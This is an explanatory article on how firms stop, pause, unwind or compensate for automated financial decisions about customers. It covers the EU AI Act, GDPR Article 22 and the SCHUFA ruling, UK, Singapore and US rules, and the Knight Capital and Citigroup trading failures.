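# When automated financial decisions about customers can be stopped, paused or undone

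## What does it mean to reverse a financial decision?

Banks, lenders, insurers, brokers and payment firms use software to make or prepare many decisions that affect their customers. A lender's scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender's system accepts or declines the application based on that score. An insurer's system sets a premium. A bank's fraud model compares a payment with the customer's usual ones, and the bank's system lets the payment through, blocks it, or freezes the account. An *automated decision* is one that software makes about a customer with no meaningful human judgement in the individual case.

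Financial firms have long used fixed rules and narrow machine-learning models for fraud detection, credit scoring and underwriting, Mills (2026) writes in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, the UK regulator of how financial firms treat their customers). More recently, firms have begun connecting general-purpose models to tools and permissions, so a model that summarises a customer's file may also be able to update it or start a payment. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 86% of the 196 responding firms were using some kind of AI (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). That figure describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

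### Recommending and acting

A fraud score affects a customer only when a person or another piece of software acts on it. If an employee looks into the case first, a wrong score may never affect the customer. But if the score feeds a rule that freezes accounts, the error affects the customer immediately, and the firm can only repair the harm afterward.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through other systems, such as starting a payment, rather than only giving advice. The industry uses the term more loosely. DIGIT reports that, of the 105 firms that answered the detailed part of the survey, 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. (A firm can be counted in more than one group.) Only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement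 at the time. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

Software may make more decisions alone than these percentages reflect, because they cover only agents. A traditional scorecard that rejects loan applicants without human review makes automated decisions but isn't an agent. The percentages also count firms regardless of size, so a small share of firms could in principle affect a large number of customers. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all those in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

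Mills describes the range between AI advice and AI action through five roles for the human. An operator asks the AI to summarise a product's terms. A collaborator compares savings accounts with the AI. A consultant gives guidance while the AI builds a plan for switching accounts. An approver signs off a transfer the AI has prepared, and an observer watches a log of actions the AI carries out within limits agreed beforehand.

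Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. An employee who approves several hundred freezes in a shift, seeing only the model's score, is probably not exercising meaningful judgement over any of them. For the purpose of correcting errors, *human review* means that a person with the authority and information to change the outcome examines the case. Some laws entitle customers to such a review.

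### Stop, hold, unwind, compensate

A firm that suspects an error has four kinds of response, and they come into play at different moments.

To *stop* a system is to prevent it from taking further actions, without undoing what it has already done. A *kill switch* is a control that immediately halts a system or cancels its open orders. A firm can also decide in advance what will trigger a stop. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of UK regulators and industry, record a suggestion that such predefined circuit breakers may be appropriate for certain higher-risk uses of AI. Customers still need decisions after a system stops. If a lender stops a faulty loan model and has nothing to replace it, nobody gets a loan. The process that takes over is called the *fallback*, and it can be an older model, a set of fixed rules, or staff.

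To *hold*, or pause, an action is to delay that one action before it takes effect. The system keeps running and other customers notice nothing. If the firm checks the action and finds a mistake, it can cancel the action and has nothing to undo. This makes a hold attractive when the delay is harmless, though delays often do cause harm.

To *unwind* an action is to cancel or offset it afterwards, so that the parties return as nearly as possible to where they were. Sometimes the firm can withdraw an instruction that has not yet been completed. More often it needs a *compensating transaction*, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund. Both actions stay on the record. A customer who pays £200 by mistake on the 3rd and gets it back on the 9th has the right balance again, but she was £200 short for six days, and the refund does not undo any other payment that failed during that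 time.

To *compensate* is to give money or another remedy for a loss whose cause the firm does not or cannot undo. A compensating transaction, despite the similar name, is a way of unwinding, and compensation covers any loss that remains afterwards. When one error has affected many people, the firm's programme to find them, correct the error and compensate them is called *remediation*.

A firm may need all four at once. A bank that discovers a fault in its fraud model might stop the model, hold the queued payments until staff review them, lift the wrongful freezes and pay for the damage.

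### The record, the transaction and the consequence

Reversing a financial decision can mean reversing the decision on the firm's record, the transaction it triggered, or the consequence in the customer's life. The following hypothetical case shows how these differ.

A woman buying a house has moved the £30,000 deposit into her current account. She must send it to her solicitor by noon on Tuesday, because the seller has a second buyer waiting and is not yet bound by a contract. On Monday morning the bank's fraud model wrongly scores the incoming £30,000 as suspicious, and the bank's system freezes the account without any employee being involved. That afternoon the £1,150 monthly payment on her existing mortgage falls due, and the bank returns it unpaid. On Wednesday morning an employee opens the file, sees that the £30,000 came from her own savings account at another bank, and lifts the freeze.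 The bank sends the mortgage payment again, but by then the seller has signed with the other buyer.

Correcting the record is the easy part of reversing a freeze, since an employee can change the account from "frozen" to "active" in a few seconds. A careful bank would also add an entry that marks the freeze as an error and keep the original entry, because the customer may later have to prove what happened. If the bank trains or tunes its fraud model on past alerts, it also has to remove the mistaken alert from that data, or the alert may count against her the next time she moves a large sum.

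The transaction takes more work to reverse, and some of that work is outside the bank's control. The second mortgage payment does not erase the return of the first, so the lender's records now show a failed payment and then a late one, perhaps with a fee. The bank can refund the fee, but only the lender can change its records, so somebody has to write and ask it to. The deposit never left the account, so there is nothing to undo. She can send it now, but it is too late to be useful.

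The bank and the lender can't bring back the house by changing entries in a ledger, and the seller did nothing wrong and owes the buyer nothing. That leaves compensation. Her survey and legal fees for the failed purchase, say £1,800, are easy to price. The loss of the house itself is harder to price, whether the next one like it costs £15,000 more or there is no other within reach of her daughter's school.

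The freeze was a hold, which looks like the most cautious of the four responses, but it caused all of the harm. If the model had been right, the same two-day freeze might have kept stolen money from disappearing. Stopping the model on Monday evening would not have helped this customer, though it would have spared the next one.

The consequence of a decision can also end while a record of it remains. If a bank wrongly declines a card at a supermarket till and the shopper pays with another card, the consequence is over within a minute, but the alert may stay in the bank's records for years.

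Mills expects retail firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or material to the customer's outcome. Whether freezing an account is "easy to reverse" depends on what the firm checks. Staff can easily change the status back on the bank's own record, so a firm that checked only this would class a freeze as safe to automate. The firm would probably apply stronger controls under Mills's other criterion, since losing access to one's money is plainly material, but only if it looks beyond its own systems when applying it.

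### What closes the window

The *reversal window* is the time during which someone can still cancel, recall or dispute an action. Several things can close it, and they may happen at different times.

The most definite limit on reversing a payment or trade is legal *finality*, the point after which law or system rules no longer let one side revoke it. Finality protects the recipient, who can ship the goods or pay a supplier without fearing that the payment will be revoked. That point differs between payment systems. Even after it, the recipient can still agree to send the money back.

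Even without such a rule, it can become too late to reverse a decision once other people have relied on it, because reversal would shift the harm to them. Once the second buyer has signed, giving the house to the first buyer would mean taking it from somebody who had no part in the bank's mistake. The same problem arises when a firm sells a customer's shares in error and the purchaser has sold them on.

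A customer may also have a strong legal claim to money that they can no longer recover in practice. For example, a customer claiming £5,000 may find only £40 left in the account that received it. A fraudster can move the money through several accounts within minutes, and an honest recipient may have spent it on rent.

A firm can't restore an earlier state without knowing what that state was and why it changed, so lost records are a separate reason a decision may be impossible to reverse. AI makes this problem worse. Mills notes that models may give different answers to similar questions, and that firms may not always be able to show how a result was produced. Some models keep learning from new data after deployment, which makes them harder to audit. Members of the AI Consortium said that outside vendors change their products, often at short notice, and that firms have limited control over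 these changes. If a lender wants to recheck a March refusal in September, for example, the model that produced the score may no longer exist in the same form. Unless the lender kept the inputs, the model version and the output, running the application again will test the current model rather than the March decision.

Whether an error is discovered late depends a good deal on its type. The woman with the frozen account knew on Monday, but a customer whom a model wrongly scores as a bad risk sees only a refusal and can't tell that it was unjustified. An inflated premium is just as hard to recognise. Customers can't be expected to report these errors, so the firm has to find them. But DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms in the detailed part of the 2026 survey had ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reviewed their systems periodically. Mills describes model drift, in which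 a model that performed well in testing becomes less reliable as products, fraud patterns and customers' behaviour change. This decline has no obvious starting date. While an error goes unnoticed, the other causes have longer to take effect, as the money travels further and old records reach their deletion date.

Finally, reversing a decision may not undo the effects of the time that has passed. Interest can roughly make up for a late payment. But a share that a firm sold by mistake in January may cost a fifth more to buy back in February, and someone has to pay the difference. A week without insurance cover does no harm if nothing happened that week, but if the customer's kitchen caught fire on the Thursday, restoring the policy from the following week does not cover the damage.

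### Degrees of reversal

Calling a decision reversible is not very informative without specifying how much of it the firm can undo, how fast, and at whose cost.

In the invented case, the wrong score and the few seconds' work needed to correct it are the same whenever the employee opens the file, but the outcome depends on how soon that happens. If the employee had opened it at eleven on Monday morning, the mortgage payment would have gone out that afternoon and the deposit would have reached the solicitor in time. The customer would have lost an hour or two and been somewhat upset. By nine on Tuesday, the mortgage payment had already bounced, but there were still three hours left to save the house purchase, and by Wednesday that time had run out.

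Correcting a mistake can burden different people even when the result on the record is the same. If the bank notices the mistake itself, writes to the mortgage lender and pays the late fee, the burden falls on the bank. If the customer has to take a day off work to make phone calls and find statements from her savings bank, the burden falls on her, although her account ends up just as active. A third party can also lose out. When a bank takes back a card payment after the shop has sent the goods, the customer gets her money back, but the shop may end up with neither the goods nor the payment.

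## What do regulators require firms to be able to stop or reverse?

A regulator can require a firm to have a way to halt an automated system. It can also require that someone be able to change the decision about an individual customer, or that the firm restore that customer to her position before the decision. A firm can meet one of these requirements and fail another. In the house purchase example, the bank's employee lifted the freeze, but the customer still lost the house.

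Rules written for AI mostly cover stopping systems and changing decisions. Legislators have largely left it to older laws on complaints, contracts and damages to put things right for the customer. The AI rules range from European Union (EU) law backed by fines to recommendations that a firm may ignore.

### Overriding a score and stopping a system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit provisions on stopping and reversing. It is a regulation, so it binds firms in every member state without further national legislation. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall on providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, which use it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

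Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (Article 14(4)(d)). They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (Article 14(4)(e)).

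In lending, the output is usually a score or a recommendation. Suppose a model treats an applicant's maternity pay as a permanent fall in income. An underwriter who notices this can set the score aside and approve the loan, which is the kind of reversal point (d) covers. But if the bank refused her in March and she took a more expensive loan elsewhere, reversing the output in September would not cancel the other lender's contract or refund the extra interest, and Article 14 does not deal with either.

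The "safe state" in point (e) is easier to picture for a robot arm than for a lender. If a lender halts a model partway through a round of cuts to credit limits, some customers will have lower limits while others in the same position do not, and new applicants will be waiting for an answer. Whether that is safe depends mostly on the lender's fallback for making decisions without the model.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what the people overseeing a system are able to do, and Article 26 adds some duties to act. The deployer, such as a lender, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty to suspend use does not oblige a lender to reopen applications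 the system has already refused.

The high-risk uses in Annex III include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the model that froze the house buyer's account would fall outside these duties, although it did her more harm than many refused loans would have. The list also omits car and home insurance and ordinary payments and trades, though separate financial rules require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately.

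These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the credit and insurance uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so an old scorecard could stay exempt for years. Once the duties apply, a firm that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

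The Act gives customers one right of their own, in Article 86. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in it and the main elements of the decision. The customer might use the explanation to show that the lender made a mistake, but would have to rely on data-protection law to get the decision changed.

### The customer's right to human intervention

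The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

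As an exception, a firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on an authorising law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something that such a law may authorise.

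Article 22 therefore gives the individual customer more than a stop button would, because she can request human intervention herself. She can't insist on a different result, since the person who intervenes may review the case properly and refuse the loan again.

The GDPR also does not guarantee a quick answer. A firm must normally tell the customer within one month what it has done about her request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. That may be tolerable for somebody appealing against a credit refusal, but the house buyer had just over a day between the freeze and her deadline. A bank could have answered her well within the legal limit and still been far too late.

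Until 2023 it was also unclear who had made the decision when one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in Case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose how it weighted the data, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

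The regional data-protection authority rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

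The Court reasoned that the narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the scoring company would escape Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the outcome was in practice settled before the lender acted.

After SCHUFA, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a lender's employee is involved at the end of the process. But the ruling leaves open how heavily the lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below 400 is clearly covered, while one that weighs the score against payslips, rent and a conversation with the applicant probably isn't. An applicant may also have to persuade two companies, because the scoring company can correct her score but only the lender can reconsider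 the loan.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026. For most personal data, a firm no longer has to fit its significant automated decisions into one of the three exceptions. Parliament kept tighter restrictions for sensitive categories such as health data, which matter much more to a life insurer than to a card company.

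In exchange, the firm must provide safeguards for every significant decision it makes about a person solely by automated means. It must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and the firm must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An employee's review is unlikely to count as meaningful if they approve several hundred freezes in a shift based on a score. Ministers can make regulations about which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

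Firms can now use automated decisions more freely, which critics may see as a loss of protection. The change makes less difference to a customer who has already received a wrong decision, because she can still ask for a human to review the decision. It is less certain whether UK courts will follow SCHUFA. The Court of Justice gave that ruling after the UK had left the EU, so UK courts may take it into account but do not have to.

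Financial regulation adds duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. Mills found this framework sound overall. Respondents to his review wanted clarity about how the existing rules apply to AI, and none of the firms among them argued for changing the accountability model.

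Mills sees the problem getting harder as firms delegate more. Questions about accuracy give way to questions about consent, accountability and redress, and responsibility becomes difficult to trace when models change or a firm relies on outside suppliers. He thinks full autonomy is unlikely to fit well with the current rules or with what UK society will accept. One of his seven priority recommendations is for the FCA to monitor the move towards autonomous models and adapt its frameworks.

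Mills's review does not bind firms, and the FCA's Board and Executive decide whether to adopt its recommendations. He expects firms to automate most readily where a task is easy to reverse. This is a forecast of what sensible firms will do, so a firm would not break a rule merely by automating something irreversible. It might well breach the Consumer Duty, however, if customers suffered harm that it should have foreseen.

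### Singapore puts the check before the action

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly mentions reversibility. This voluntary guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and covers AI agents in any sector. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

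According to IMDA, the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors including the range of actions it can take (its "action-space"), whether those actions are reversible, and how autonomous it is. The range of actions depends mainly on the tools and permissions the firm gives the agent, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A firm can adjust range and autonomy separately. An agent with permission only to read customer files may plan its own work quite freely and still be unable to change an address or send money. If the firm gives the same agent permission to make payments, it creates the problem of how to reverse them, even if the agent's instructions are very detailed.

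IMDA recommends that firms define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next step, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. These checkpoints hold an action before it happens, so there is nothing to reverse. IMDA's levels of human involvement resemble the five roles that Mills describes, but they specify which actions are held. At the highest level, a person approves every action. At the next, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can pause the agent or take over. At the third, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest level, nobody approves actions while the agent works, though the firm may audit them afterwards.

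This kind of audit is much more useful for actions that can still be corrected when the auditor finds them. A weekly audit is probably enough if an agent has put customers in the wrong mailing group, but if it has sent £8,000 to the wrong account, the money may be gone long before the auditor checks the log.

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. Like Mills, it worries about reviewers relying too readily on the machine, which it calls automation bias. It advises firms to audit whether their human oversight still works, for example by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Neither figure means much alone. A reviewer who never overrides an agent may be supervising a very good one, but if she also approves each payment within two seconds, she is more likely to be approving them without checking.

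### What Singapore's financial regulator expects

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty for that alone. But MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is, so a bank is unlikely to treat the guidelines as optional.

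Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on board oversight and on systems for finding and assessing AI risks. The life-cycle controls, which include those that would stop or correct a system, start later, on 7 October 2028 according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of regulation. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, lists human oversight, testing and cybersecurity among these controls. A firm could therefore have a good inventory of its AI systems for a year before MAS expects the full set of controls over them.

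The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects stronger controls where AI has a high impact on customers. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives credit decisions and insurance underwriting as examples. These uses are high-impact partly because errors may unfairly deny people access to financial products. For low-impact uses such as proofreading emails, basic policies are enough.

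ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, commented on the draft in January. It asked when MAS would expect a true kill switch, which disables a high-risk system immediately, and when a milder control would be enough. It said kill switches may not be feasible for some architectures.

ASIFMA's examples of milder controls include rate limiting, which caps how many actions a system can take in a given time so that an error spreads more slowly, and fallback routing, which sends new cases to another process. They also include feature flags, which are software settings that turn one function off, and scoped disablement, which shuts a system down for only part of its work, such as one product. A lender that found its model wrongly refusing self-employed applicants could send those applicants to staff and leave the model running for everyone else.

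A narrow control of this sort will often be better for customers than a full shutdown because fewer of them have to wait, so the request for clarity seems fair. The objection about feasibility is weaker because ASIFMA does not explain which architectures it has in mind, and a firm that can't disable a high-risk system by any of these methods has no good way of containing an error. The Business Times's account of the final controls includes human oversight, monitoring and change management but does not mention kill switches, so it does not settle ASIFMA's question.

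ASIFMA also objected to the draft's reference to the reproducibility of results, which affects whether a firm can later correct a decision. It called reproducibility unrealistic for AI models, especially those that are continuously updated, and asked MAS to focus instead on whether outsiders can audit the firm's processes and methods. That would hurt a customer disputing an old refusal, unless the lender had kept the records of her case. An auditor might confirm that the lender tested its model properly but be unable to tell what the model did with her application.

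ASIFMA also argued that firms should not have to meet the life-cycle expectations for AI that runs entirely inside a supplier's environment and that they do not procure, configure or manage. MAS has kept firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate. If a firm can't bring the risk within its own limits, MAS says it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the supplier's AI. This can be hard in practice. If a small insurer's only claims software has a supplier's AI built in, the insurer may have to stop processing claims to suspend the AI.

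MAS moved closer to the industry's position on some other points. It does not require a dedicated AI committee where existing governance is adequate, and it replaced the proposed 12-month transition with the two phases. It has deferred the question of agents to a consultation, planned for 2027, on what further guidance would be useful. Before the Guidelines came out, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had not committed to mandating SAFR, an industry framework for controlling agents' actions.

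### American rules on models and refusals

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so a borrower refused by software has no general federal right to have a person reconsider. Two older sets of rules partly overlap with Article 22. One applies to the bank's model, and the other to the letter the bank sends the customer.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main guidance on models for fifteen years. It covered quantitative models of all kinds, most of which were not considered AI. Banks were to have people with enough independence and influence to challenge a model and get it changed. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved the deficiencies.

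In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that still covers conventional credit-scoring models but excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money has to follow more general expectations about risk management, which seems backwards if the concern is actions that are hard to undo. Supervisory guidance does not have the force of law in the United States, and this guidance is meant to protect the bank from relying on bad models. Customers benefit when a bank withdraws a faulty model, but they can't use the guidance to demand a new decision.

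Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B expressly bars the lender from saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that its internal policies required the refusal. These requirements apply even if the lender's model is too complicated to explain.

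Specific reasons give the applicant a chance to spot an error. "Insufficient credit score" would not help her, but if the letter mentions a missed payment on a car loan and she has never owned a car, she knows what to dispute. But the lender does not have to reconsider just because she writes back. The notice requirement applies to credit, so a customer whose current account is frozen would not get a notice.

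### Paying for the damage

Article 82 is the closest the GDPR comes to restoring a customer's position. It entitles a person to compensation for financial or non-financial damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. If a bank follows every safeguard but makes an honest mistake about a customer, and corrects it when she complains, she may have no claim under Article 82 for her loss. Even where there is an infringement, the customer must prove damage. The Court of Justice held in May 2023 (Case C-300/21) that an infringement alone is not enough, although the damage does not have to reach any particular level of seriousness.

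In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. In some cases, it would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as a lost house purchase or a higher interest rate.

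Under the UK's Consumer Duty, a firm that finds its own acts or omissions have caused retail customers foreseeable harm must take appropriate action to put things right, which can include paying redress. This applies whether the mistake came from an AI agent, a spreadsheet or an employee, and the customer does not have to show that the firm broke data-protection law.

In Singapore, ASIFMA asked MAS for guidance on what form an appropriate redress channel should take when firms use AI in customer-facing processes. The request is reasonable, because a firm could meet a vague expectation without helping customers. For example, it could let customers complain through a web form and receive a clear explanation from someone who has no authority to refund them.

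## How is an automated system stopped, and can the trades it has made be cancelled?

Stopping an automated system usually takes several steps, and their order matters. Trading firms have the most experience with this, because regulators required them to have kill switches long before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account.

Suppose a broker's AI agent is moving 300 customers from one exchange-traded fund to a cheaper one. For each customer, it sells the old fund and then buys the new one. At 10:20 an employee notices that the agent is buying the wrong fund. By then it has completed both trades for 70 customers, and for another 50 it has sold the old fund but not yet bought anything.

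The broker first has to block new actions, because if it starts by cancelling orders, the agent may replace them as fast as they disappear. It should block them outside the agent, for instance at the gateway through which all the firm's orders leave, because telling the agent to stop relies on the software that has gone wrong. The broker then cancels the open orders, which have reached an exchange but have not yet been accepted by anyone. The exchange can still complete a trade before the cancellation arrives, so the broker has to compare its records with the exchange's before it knows what its customers own.

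Next it withdraws the agent's access, including passwords, keys and permissions. Blocking only one route might not stop any further orders the agent has scheduled for 2 p.m. or any part of the job it has passed to another agent.

The remaining 50 customers are holding cash. The broker can buy the right fund for them by hand or buy back the old one, in either case at that day's prices. If the market rises 2% before the broker decides, a customer with £20,000 in cash misses a £400 gain.

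The fallback then applies to the 180 customers the agent had not reached. In this case, staff could probably postpone the work for a week without much harm. The stop does not help the 70 customers who own the wrong fund, because their trades have already gone through.

### The rules for trading firms

In the EU, Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including client orders, on any or all of the trading venues it connects to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. With that information it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest, much like the scoped disablement that ASIFMA described to MAS.

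Article 12 applies whether or not the algorithm counts as AI, so it does not depend on the AI Act's postponed duty to make high-risk systems interruptible. In December 2024, Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 12 Kill functionality* listed it as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes. The UK kept the article after leaving the EU, and its wording was still the same in April 2026 in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter of UK law that contains it. However, a February copy of the section, *Means to ensure resilience*, carries a warning that the official editors have yet to add some amendments.

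Stopping an automated system involves more than cancelling its orders. Article 14 of the same EU regulation also requires firms to have a policy for using the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and another way of managing the remaining orders and positions.

A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to cancel its orders, so the exchange needs to be able to cancel them too. Under the UK text in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a trading venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and cannot delete them for technical reasons, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The EU text, which Better Regulation reproduces, lets the venue suspend a member's or a single trader's access on its own initiative.

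The US rule applies earlier in the process, mainly requiring brokers to stop bad orders before they leave the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and brokers with direct access to exchanges have had to comply since July 2011. They need controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. If the controls work, blocking bad orders is better for everyone than cancelling them afterwards.

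### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in ordinary software that did not involve AI. The fullest account is the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

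Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight wrote new code for it so that customers could take part in a programme for retail orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

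A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It was also short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own.

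From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

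Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The previous version contained Power Peg, and the incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. Removing the new code must have seemed sensible to the staff, since the trouble had begun on the day the new programme started, and going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad release.

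Knight needed to disconnect the router first and look for the cause afterwards. Cancelling open orders would not have been enough, because the router kept producing new ones and the exchanges kept filling them. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees through such an incident and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router handled about 1% of US share trading, and disconnecting it wrongly would have been a serious mistake, so it is understandable that staff without written authority would look for a less drastic fix first.

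Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million to an earlier error, in October 2011, when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send bad orders. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

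### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London business made a typing error, and the firm's controls stopped most of the resulting trades. This was not an AI failure either.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, that created an order to sell shares worth $444 billion.

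The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, explains in its *Final Notice* (2024) why the form failed to expose the mistake. A data feed was down and the software substituted a price of minus one, so the field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked about right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks that a trader could override, and the trader overrode them all at once. A warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom of the list, but because of the missing data it contained only a message that the system could not find the figure.

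The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the amounts that each control stopped. "Hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trading system rejected about $7 billion more, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that splits a large order into small pieces and sells them over the day. While it was selling, four other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries by the time the trader cancelled what was left, and it lost $48 million.

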